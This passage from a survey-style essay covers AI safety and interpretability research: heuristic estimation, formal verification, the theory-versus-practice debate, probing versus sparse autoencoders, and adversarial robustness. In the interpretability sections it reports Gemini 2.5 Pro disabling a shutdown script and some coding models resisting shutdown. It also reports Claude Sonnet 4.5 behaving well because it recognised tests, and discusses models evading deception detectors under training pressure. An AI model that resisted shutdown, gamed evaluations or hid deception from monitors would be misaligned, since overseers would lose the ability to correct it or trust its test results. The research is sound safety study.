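Random testing would need the three million failure-free trials mentioned earlier to support such a figure. If an analyst then discovers that two of the units respond to the same feature and always activate together, the estimate rises to $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If all six respond to that feature, it rises to 10%.

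Before the discovery, the estimate was too low by a factor of ten or 100,000, and nothing in the calculation showed this. A proven limit of 10% stays true whatever anyone discovers later, but the reliability of a heuristic estimate depends on how well people have searched for reasons against it. The presumption of independence is least safe where training or an attacker could have coordinated the parts.

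A heuristic argument also differs from sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of the centre's researchers, illustrates this with prime factors. In a smaller version of the example, someone wants to know how many of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 have an even number of prime factors, but has checked only the first eight. Three of them do: 1 (with none), 4 and 6. Extrapolating from these eight gives 375,000. In a heuristic argument, one counts the three and presumes that the 999,992 unchecked numbers are split evenly, which gives 499,999. The true figure is 499,735. The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. This matters because a model might behave well only while somebody is testing it.

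ARC's best method for networks calculates the mean, variance and finer statistics of each layer from those of the previous layer, instead of running inputs through the network. It keeps more of these statistics for greater precision. For example, if a ReLU unit's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by 0.06.

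### Results on random networks

ARC hopes to show that, for any type of network, a calculation of this sort can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling with the same effort. It calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. The 2026 account reports an algorithm that beats sampling on simple layered networks with random weights. ARC also reported relatively general methods for a family of related problems and described its theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022. It has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

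Presuming independence is most likely to work for random networks, because they have learned nothing. Training creates the kind of coordination that breaks the presumption. ARC argues that whenever an estimate fails badly, there must be some structural reason, which one could find and use to correct the estimate. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The structure of a trained network may also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs, so ARC wants to record structure as training creates it instead of searching for it in the finished weights.

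More direct evidence about rare behaviour comes from *Low probability estimation*, a talk for FAR.AI, which reports that methods using a network's internals estimate the chance of rare outputs better than naive sampling does. The team has since moved to simpler, random networks to develop the theory, so a usable estimate for a chatbot is still some way off. With such an estimate, ARC would train the model until its estimated risk of catastrophe was acceptably low. The estimate would need to be very accurate, because training would exploit any error in it, just as a strong optimiser exploits an approximate goal.

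Success might not make networks understandable to people either. 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of one of ARC's posts, says the explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the model, because an algorithm will process them. The explanations could support a claim about risk, but an outsider would have to trust the algorithm.

### Proofs written by machines

AI systems now write formal proofs of new mathematics and of the correctness of programs. Tegmark reports their success rates with Dafny, Rust and Lean. Separately, success on an older set of Dafny problems rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. If proofs are becoming easier to write, verifying AI might become easier too.

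The proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts: a general argument, written once, that a certain program never overstates a model's accuracy, and a run of that program on a particular model's weights. An AI system could reduce the human effort by writing many more such arguments and trying thousands of simplifications that no person would have the patience to test. This might help a great deal, since the guarantees are loose because good simplifications are scarce. But the program would still have to run, and an AI system can't find a short proof of a claim that has none.

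The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that two people built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. (One of them, Stanley Bak, is also an organiser.) It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of published research, settled 3,164. This suggests that AI has greatly reduced the labour of building a competitive verifier. It hasn't obviously extended what verifiers can settle, because Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques and settled slightly fewer questions than the winner.

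Checking a finished proof takes little computation, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't show whether the statement is the right one. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a network is safe for every input between 0.2 and 0.3, and accidentally writes "at least 0.3 and at most 0.2". No input meets that condition, so the statement is true of every network, and an AI system will prove it immediately. If the same system writes both the statement and the proof, a person has to read the statement especially carefully, because a system rewarded for finished proofs has a strong incentive to choose a statement that is easy to prove.

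The language for stating what to verify has also been a bottleneck. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the term "properties" rather than "specifications". The competition's older format could not directly express a claim that compares two runs of the same network, such as "raising this input never lowers the output". The 2026 format can, and the organisers included 50 such claims about the aircraft networks. Four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

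## The argument that practice should lead

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for work he and Ben Recht had done ten years earlier. He told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. He also said that alchemy "worked" and had led to many inventions, Synced (2017) reported. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but, according to *Google AI Expert*, considered AI too important to society for such slapdash methods.

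Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. Engineers, he argued, have almost always built things before anyone had the theory: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the computer before computer science. Theorists prefer simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge, and LeCun blamed this kind of objection for the ten years or more in which researchers abandoned networks that already worked well. Using only methods that one can prove things about, he wrote, is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. (*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018)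 replies that the light is a sensible place to start if you want to understand the terrain rather than find the keys.)

Rahimi and Recht had not asked anyone to stop, though. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explains that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more theorems, and that they didn't want innovation to slow down. One of their complaints was that developers adjust a network's design until the standard training algorithm works on it. A better algorithm may then give worse results on new data because the network was designed around the standard one. Controlled experiments could separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the design.

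The two sides therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. LeCun's historical claim still matters because it directly contradicts the view that theory must come before methods.

### Engines, telescopes, reactors and ciphers

LeCun gives no dates. Here are some for two of his examples and for two inventions that he doesn't mention:

| Invention | First working example | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712, Newcomen's mine pump | 1824, Carnot's limit; 1850s, the laws of thermodynamics |
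| Telescope | 1608, Dutch spectacle makers | 1611, Kepler's account of how its lenses work |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942, Chicago | 1933, the idea of a chain reaction; 1939, an explanation of fission |
| Public-key cryptography | 1977, the RSA cipher | 1976, Diffie and Hellman's definition |

The steam engine fits his claim best. Engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot asked how much work they could possibly get from heat. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives it off at $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction

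$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 19%. Newcomen's engines achieved about 1%, so their builders could improve them a great deal without knowing the limit.

LeCun compares Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. But Watt's work also supports Rahimi, because Watt did the kind of careful experiment that Rahimi and Recht were asking for, even though he had no theory of thermodynamics. In the 1760s he measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used and found that each stroke took several times the volume of the cylinder. Most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled with water on every stroke. Watt moved the cooling to a separate vessel, which greatly reduced the waste.

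The telescope is a weaker example. Ibn al-Haytham had written a major work on optics almost six centuries earlier, and Kepler explained the telescope within three years of its invention and used his theory to propose a better design. Theory could also mislead. Newton concluded that no combination of lenses could remove the coloured fringes in telescopes, and in 1758 John Dollond patented one that did. The computer hardly fits, since in 1936, years before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer, Turing proved his theorem about what programs can't decide.

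The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, couldn't learn by letting a few reactors run out of control, so they needed to know how fast the reaction would grow. In their reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, so the number doubled after about 1,150 generations. If a generation had lasted a thousandth of a second, the power would have doubled about every second. But a small share of neutrons emerge seconds after the atom splits, which raises the average generation time to roughly a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about two minutes. The physicists knew before they started the reactor that this would leave plenty of time to push in a control rod by hand.

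They also built more than a dozen smaller test piles first. Even then, their theory was incomplete. In 1944 a much larger reactor at Hanford shut down within hours because it produced xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The engineers got it running again by loading fuel into extra channels that they had included as a safety margin.

Steam boilers were dangerous too, so danger alone doesn't explain why theory came first for reactors. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Thermodynamics existed by then but didn't prevent such accidents. Better materials, pressure tests, inspections and legal codes eventually made boilers much safer. Engineers ran these machines unsafely and without understanding them, but they could keep learning because each explosion was local and left a wreck to examine.

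Ciphers also have opponents, and an opponent who breaks one has every reason to keep that secret. For about three centuries people called the Vigenère cipher indecipherable, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general method for breaking it in 1863. A mine owner could see whether the pump was working, but a general could not see that an enemy was reading his letters, because they still arrived as usual. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares cryptography before modern theory to alchemy, partly for this reason and partly because its practitioners had tricks but little understanding of why they worked.

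Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman began instead by defining a public-key cipher as one that lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but lets only the holder of a secret key read it. They did not have such a cipher, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one, RSA, the following year. Nobody has proved that RSA is secure, and Shamir soon broke a rival cipher that also came with a mathematical argument that it would be hard to break. Cryptographers used the theory to decide what to look for and to identify their assumptions, and they learned which ciphers to trust from decades of attacks.

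Practice can therefore lead when failures are tolerable and visible. Language models met both conditions for a long time, because anybody can see whether a translation is good. But according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, research on explanations lacks the clear signal of progress that benchmarks gave deep learning. They therefore doubt that foundations will emerge from ad-hoc methods, and expect more methods to add to the confusion. They concede that quick experiments may help users sooner, but think that good foundations would save researchers years of dead ends.

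### Giving explanations a job

If the missing signal is the problem, researchers can create one by giving an interpretability method a practical task and comparing its performance with that of simpler methods that aren't designed to explain anything.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes to answer them from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. An ordinary probe can use all 3,584 activations in a layer. The alternative probes used the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. There was good reason to expect these to work better with little data, because a probe with 3,584 adjustable weights can easily fit a coincidental pattern in 20 examples, and this is less likely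 with 16 meaningful features.

The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods on each question and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance on the final test fell slightly. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one answer much rarer than the other, but the autoencoders still did not meaningfully improve average performance. They also did not beat an ordinary probe when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

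Ordinary probes also often did better than autoencoder probes on eight questions tested with inputs unlike the training data, such as sentences in another language. One question was whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The autoencoder probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Some of these readable features had matched the answers only by coincidence, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the probe's chance of ranking a random "yes" above a random "no" by 2.4 percentage points.

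In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results on detecting harmful requests. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, kept 1,014 for validation, and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The prompts included some harmful requests with jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

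An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar test set. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar test set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information about harm. This can happen even if the reconstruction looks excellent. If the direction that indicates harm accounts for 0.1% of the total variation in the activations, an autoencoder that ignores it can still reconstruct 99.9% of the variation. *Takeaways From Our Recent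 Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets. The team then removed these differences. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets. Smith and colleagues suspect they could have found the problem with simpler methods, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in their own data.

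The DeepMind team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, though they didn't call it useless. They also didn't claim to know why it had failed. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the autoencoder might have missed a concept that was there.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replied with a theoretical argument that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of features under superposition. Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, along directions 120 degrees apart. A linear readout of feature 1 should give 1 for the first direction and 0 for the other two, but any linear readout that gives 0 for both of those gives 0 for everything. *Sparse coding* instead looks for the fewest active features that could have produced the two numbers for each input.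 If the three directions are known and features can't be negative, this correctly identifies features 1 and 3 even if they have never appeared together. So the probe that did so well on DeepMind's prompts has a predictable weakness, though it evidently didn't matter much there.

### The pragmatic programme

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had responded to its disappointment with a general approach, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, find a *proxy task* (a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal), and try the simplest methods first. Researchers can also follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests what they think they have found.

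The team's main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model and had derived the vector from a single pair of prompts, yet sparse autoencoders did no better.

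A second example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence about that model in that situation, but other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions.

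Nanda, who leads the team, had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with him, Nanda now thinks detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful, as long as other techniques help fill the gaps.

### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares working without a full understanding of a network to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters if future AI looks very different from today's.

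He doesn't accept that ambitious research lacks a signal. Researchers can take the circuit that supposedly explains a behaviour, replace everything outside it with average values, and check whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 the best-known circuit for the Juana-and-Kristi task contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and passed a slightly stricter version of the test.

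The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges. His team trained new models with very few connections so that their circuits would be simple, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. He expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models, but this is unproven. He also reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could take it as evidence that the current techniques are inadequate.

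One commenter doubted that the goal is attainable even in principle. To be sure of an answer about a model, a person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and no one can hold that much detail in mind. Also, when an experimenter removes a component, other components may take over its function, as in the four-unit network described earlier. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

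The DeepMind team wants that too, and doesn't dispute that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. It claims that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with a proxy task. Another commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to say in advance what a great discovery will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton considering only plans that would prove useful within ten years. This example is weak because it picks out a theorist who succeeded. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, which favours more theory, warns of "elegance traps", in which researchers keep extending a promising programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas.

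### Is a network too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more fundamental objection to the ambitious programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but the explanation people want is about a paragraph long. They argue that if a kilobyte of text could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. They suggest following the example of meteorologists, who forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

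They support this with past disappointments. One kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one collection of text and a different kind in another. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the question format changed slightly.

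The argument from size is weaker than it seems. A telephone directory may have a million entries, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number. Many of a language model's parameters may likewise store facts, and an explanation of how the model uses those facts doesn't have to list them. Operators also rarely need to explain the whole model at once. Gao's small circuits each describe one behaviour, which is enough for some purposes.

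The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Gross and colleagues faced a version of this problem when tiny errors they couldn't explain ruined their proofs, even for very small models. The DeepMind team suspects that networks combine some readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and reports little progress on understanding that tail.

But the weather analogy doesn't count against theory in general. Forecasters rely on the physics of fluids, and thermodynamics describes steam without tracking each molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott are in effect arguing for theory at a higher level, and they favour *representation engineering*, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But representation engineering also has trouble with unusual cases, for the same reason steering vectors do.

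### What 2026 has added

Neither programme's 2026 results have settled the argument. On the ambitious side, the Alignment Research Center beat sampling on random networks (see the previous section), which is progress on theory but not yet on trained models. In January, a post called *AlgZoo* presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that no one had yet interpreted. These models are useful test cases, but they also suggest that a full explanation of a chatbot is far off.

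Cheng and colleagues measured what ordinary requests can achieve, and Ladner and Althoff tested how stable autoencoder features are. Both measurements are useful, but the pragmatic programme's best-known successes, the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the shutdown investigation, date from 2025. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six orientations in the field, and count the fidelity of proxy tasks among its open problems.

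### When the task is a poor stand-in

Nobody can yet test a method on the future systems that worry the DeepMind team most, so the value of testing on current tasks depends on whether they resemble the ways those systems will fail. For example, the team notes that a lie detector might recognise only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a collection of such lies but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

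Suppose the detector catches 95% of explicit lies and 5% of strategic ones. It would score 95% on a test containing only explicit lies, but if nine out of ten lies in actual use are strategic, it would catch only 14% of them overall. Testing it on more explicit lies would make the 95% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 14%. To notice the problem, somebody needs an idea of what other kinds of lies are possible, which is at least the beginning of a theory.

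The team recommends regularly attacking one's own proxy tasks and changing the kind of data, as Smith and colleagues did with new jailbreaks. That helps, but although those jailbreaks were new to the probe, the researchers chose them from known types, and an attacker could invent a new type. In a different exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. The DeepMind team values this work but points out that the searchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could find part of the answer. A model that acquired a hidden goal by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

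A signal can also become unreliable when developers train against it. If they train a model until a detector no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the detector misses. One commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become, and hopes that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that researchers who pursue both understanding and a better score will end up pursuing only the score. This isn't inevitable, since a task can require researchers to predict correctly what a change inside the model will do. But a prediction that succeeds on today's models may fail on a very different one.

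The DeepMind team says that the tasks available for some important problems are extremely limited, and it usually prefers to wait until more capable models make better ones possible. Waiting is reasonable if the first failures are small and visible, but not if the first serious failure does great harm or the model hides it. Anyone who trusted the 0% score on Anthropic's tests would have taken it for a success. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it was being tested, which gave the researchers something to investigate, but a later model might recognise a test and not mention it.

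## The argument for developing theory and practice together

Supporters of the pragmatic and ambitious programmes disagree about which kind of work an additional researcher should do, but each group wants the other's work to continue. Supporters of co-development make the stronger claim that theory and practice correct each other's mistakes, so either would go wrong on its own.

Been Kim argued for developing the theory and practice of interpretability together in *Been Kim*, a short essay written at Google Brain for the start of 2023. Researchers had built their tools by trial and error, and many of the tools behaved unexpectedly. Some produced indistinguishable explanations for trained and untrained networks.

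Kim wants principles to guide trial and error. For example, a team at the University of Tübingen found that image networks rely on texture, such as an elephant's skin, more than on shape. If an interpretability tool highlights the elephant's outline, someone who knows this will doubt that the network recognised the shape. Practice also helps theory. After convolutional networks did well in 2012, many theorists tried to work out why convolutions help.

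Kim models the joint development of theory and practice on drug development, which combines clinical trials with biology and genetics. The comparison favours practice more than it may seem to, because regulators approve a drug mainly on trial evidence that it works, and doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies mood. But trials can show that a drug works only because doctors agree on what counts as recovery. Explanation research mostly lacks such an agreement, so Kim's programme also needs the definitions that Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for. Kim's essay doesn't say what to do when practice gets far ahead of theory.

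### Safety and capability at 45 degrees

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a rule for a similar imbalance in July 2024, and Chao Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed it into a research plan in *Towards AI-45° Law*. The rule is that AI should advance along a 45-degree line on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. This "law" is a recommendation, unlike a scaling law, which describes measurements. Yang and colleagues think AI is currently far below the line because developers build a model first and patch its weaknesses afterwards.

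According to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), short-term departures from the 45° line between safety and performance are acceptable, but long-term ones in either direction are not. Too much emphasis on safety would hold back development and industrial use. This position is quite different from requiring theory before deployment.

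The angle depends on the units chosen. Suppose a new model scores 70% on an exam where the old one scored 50%, and resists 90% of attacks where the old one resisted 80%. In percentage points, capability rose by 20 and safety by only 10, so the new model falls below the line. But if we measure the percentage reduction in failures, the same model is above the line, because exam mistakes fell by 40% and successful attacks by 50%.

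Thresholds are easier to apply because a developer doesn't have to compare units of safety with units of capability. Yang and colleagues adopt five "red lines" from an international group of scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, cyberattacks, deception, and help with weapons. They add "yellow lines", which are early-warning levels of capability. A model needs only basic testing below these levels and stricter safeguards above them.

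### Three layers borrowed from causal theory

To keep safety in step with capability, Yang and colleagues sort safety methods into three layers, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions by how much causal knowledge they require. The first rung covers associations, such as a falling barometer predicting rain. The second covers interventions, such as pushing the needle down by hand, which doesn't bring rain. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether it would have rained yesterday if the air pressure had stayed high.

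| Layer | Step on the ladder | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Fine-tuning on good answers, removing the influence of unwanted data |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Human feedback, mechanistic interpretability, adversarial training |
| Reflectable | Counterfactual | World models, reflection on values, counterfactual explanations |

Pearl's ladder is proper theory. Correlations alone are generally not enough to answer a question about interventions, which is why a probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds, while an interchange intervention can. Yang and colleagues mostly use the ladder to classify methods. For instance, they put human feedback and mechanistic interpretability in the same layer, although feedback can change a model's behaviour without explaining anything about it. Putting a method in a higher layer doesn't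 prove that it makes a model safer.

The laboratory works on theory and applications at the same time. Xinhua Silk Road reports that the laboratory has researched causal reasoning and formal verification, including a first application to checking software. The laboratory has also tested nearly a hundred large models and worked with more than 30 Shanghai hospitals to set up an evaluation centre for medical models. The article is promotional and doesn't show whether the theory improved the tests. The history of robust image networks gives a better idea of what theory can contribute.

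### Extra data for robust networks

Adversarial training came first, in 2017. Schmidt and colleagues then found that networks trained this way resisted attacks much better on their training images than on new ones, even though they classified about 87% of unaltered new images correctly. This gap led them to prove that robust learning can need more data than standard learning.

Labelled pictures are expensive, so Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the extra examples in Schmidt's simple task don't need labels. In their method, *self-training*, the learner trains on a few labelled examples, guesses the labels of the others, and then averages the examples, using the guesses as labels.

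If two guesses in three are right, the wrong third cancels half of the right ones, and the average contains a third of the true pattern. The pattern still points in the right direction, which is all this classifier needs. The attacker exploits the noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Nine times as many examples therefore cut the noise to a third as well, which makes up for the wrong guesses. Carmon and colleagues' general guarantee requires 72 times as many examples as the matching guarantee for labelled data, a large factor but one that doesn't grow with the number of entries in each example.

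They then tried this on real pictures, selecting 500,000 from the large collection that CIFAR-10 came from and using an ordinary network to predict their labels. A new network, trained adversarially on these and the original CIFAR-10 pictures, got 62.5% of attacked pictures right. The best earlier result in their comparison without extra pictures was 55.4%, from TRADES, a method that penalises a network for changing its answer under attack.

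Adding 531,000 unlabeled pictures to the training data raised robust accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 75.3% to 86.0%. Adding the same pictures with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the pictures themselves.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the extra pictures with artificial ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10's original 50,000 training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million generated pictures to train the network that reached 74%.

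| CIFAR-10 network | Extra pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real, unlabelled | 62.5% |
| Best network before Gowal and colleagues | None | 57.14% |
| The same, with extra data | Real | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Generated | 66.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 74% |

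The first three results come from different attacks than the last four, so one can't subtract across the two groups.

### How much credit the theorem deserves

Carmon and colleagues write that noticing the value of unlabelled examples in Schmidt's simple task led them to the experiment. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also starts from the finding that robustness needs more data, and reports that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled pictures gave. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from the same kind of task at about the same time.

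Ordinary experience gave little reason to try *unlabelled* pictures, though a sceptic could say that more data is the first thing anyone tries when a network does well on its training pictures and badly on new ones. Another group had already improved robustness by first training on a larger labelled collection. But when Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled pictures without adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by only 0.4 points and robust accuracy was zero, so a developer who had tried them in the usual way would probably have given up.

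In the first group of results, robust accuracy rose by 16.7 points, 9.6 from TRADES and 7.1 from the unlabelled pictures. Even if we credit the theorem with the whole gain from the pictures, it accounts for less than half of the increase. TRADES, though, also came from theory, in this case an analysis of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) improved robustness further through tuning, by giving the unlabelled pictures slightly more weight.

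The gain from generated pictures is harder to explain with the theorem. Its lower limit on the number of examples applies to every learning method, including training an image generator on the examples and then a classifier on the generator's output. If the original 50,000 pictures had contained too little information for a robust accuracy above 57%, generating more pictures from them couldn't have helped. Doing so added nine points, so earlier methods must have made poor use of the original pictures.

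Gowal and colleagues gained 0.93 points even from extremely blurry pictures drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class. They worked out that generated data should help when the network that labels the pictures is accurate, the generator does not produce pictures that fool that network, and every realistic picture has some chance of appearing. But researchers still had to choose the generator by experiment. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), only one of three generators, a diffusion model, prevented robustness from deteriorating late in training.

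The theorem also didn't predict the size of any gain, because real images don't follow the simple task's distribution. According to *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), more data can even widen the difference between robust and standard models. The rise from 66% to 74% also involved larger networks, better generators and far more computing power.

So the theorem was a major reason researchers tried unlabelled pictures, but it contributed very little to what happened later. Practical work also exposed a fault in the definition the theorists had started from. By pushing robustness this far, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes the definition permits make a picture's original label wrong.

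Interpretability researchers rarely have a shared numerical measure of progress, but they can sometimes test an explanation by changing a model's design. An induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in a text, normally needs two layers because one component must first pass on information about the previous token. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues built this step into a model's attention. As expected from the explanation, one-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

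### The right mix depends on the purpose

Barez and colleagues don't recommend one mix of theory and practice for everybody. They match each of their six research orientations to a purpose and rate its prospects:

| Orientation | Purpose | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Immediate safety measures | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Ruling out harmful behaviour in the long term | Long | Low | High |
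| Developmental | Explaining how abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping a model as it trains | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Explanations that ordinary users can ask a model for | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis on a scale people can't manage | Short | Medium | Low |

A company that is releasing a chatbot next month and wants to catch dangerous requests should start with the first row. A regulator who must be sure that a model has no hidden goal needs the second row, because a model's own report can't establish that something is absent. The fourth row is useful to a laboratory in the middle of a training run, which can still change the data, but is of little use to an outsider with only the finished model.

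Barez and colleagues say that teams can combine orientations. For example, a team could ask a model to explain its answer, treat the explanation as a hypothesis, and test it by changing the activations it refers to. The explanation is quick to get but unreliable, and the slower experiment adds causal evidence.

The ratings are the survey's judgments, not measurements. The "high" rating for robustness to deception assumes a complete understanding of a model, which nobody has yet. Still, the only orientation rated high against deception is also slow and hard to scale, so none of the orientations in the table suits someone who expects deceptive models soon.

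### What a shortage of time changes

Wentworth once expected his theoretical programme to take about eight years. If AI systems that can deceive their testers arrive in four, a theory on that schedule will come too late for them. Technology can also overtake a practical plan, as it did with ARIA's specialised proof-writing systems. (Machine-written proofs may speed up some theory, but nobody knows by how much.)

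But mistakes also do more damage on a short schedule. Suppose a model causes serious harm in one task out of a million. If a laboratory gives it 1,000 tasks a day, the first failure will come after nearly three years on average, and the staff can study it before the next one. If a company releases the model straight away and customers give it 100 million tasks a day, there will be about 100 failures on the first day. People can therefore use the same forecast to argue for skipping slow theory or for slowing deployment.

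Developing theory and practice together makes the most sense here if researchers choose theory they can finish in time. The theorem about data appeared within a year of Mądry and colleagues' method, and Carmon and colleagues' experiment followed 13 months after the theorem. A definition or an impossibility result can take even less time. But quick exchanges between theory and practice don't guarantee quick success. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison still fails on about a quarter of attacked images.

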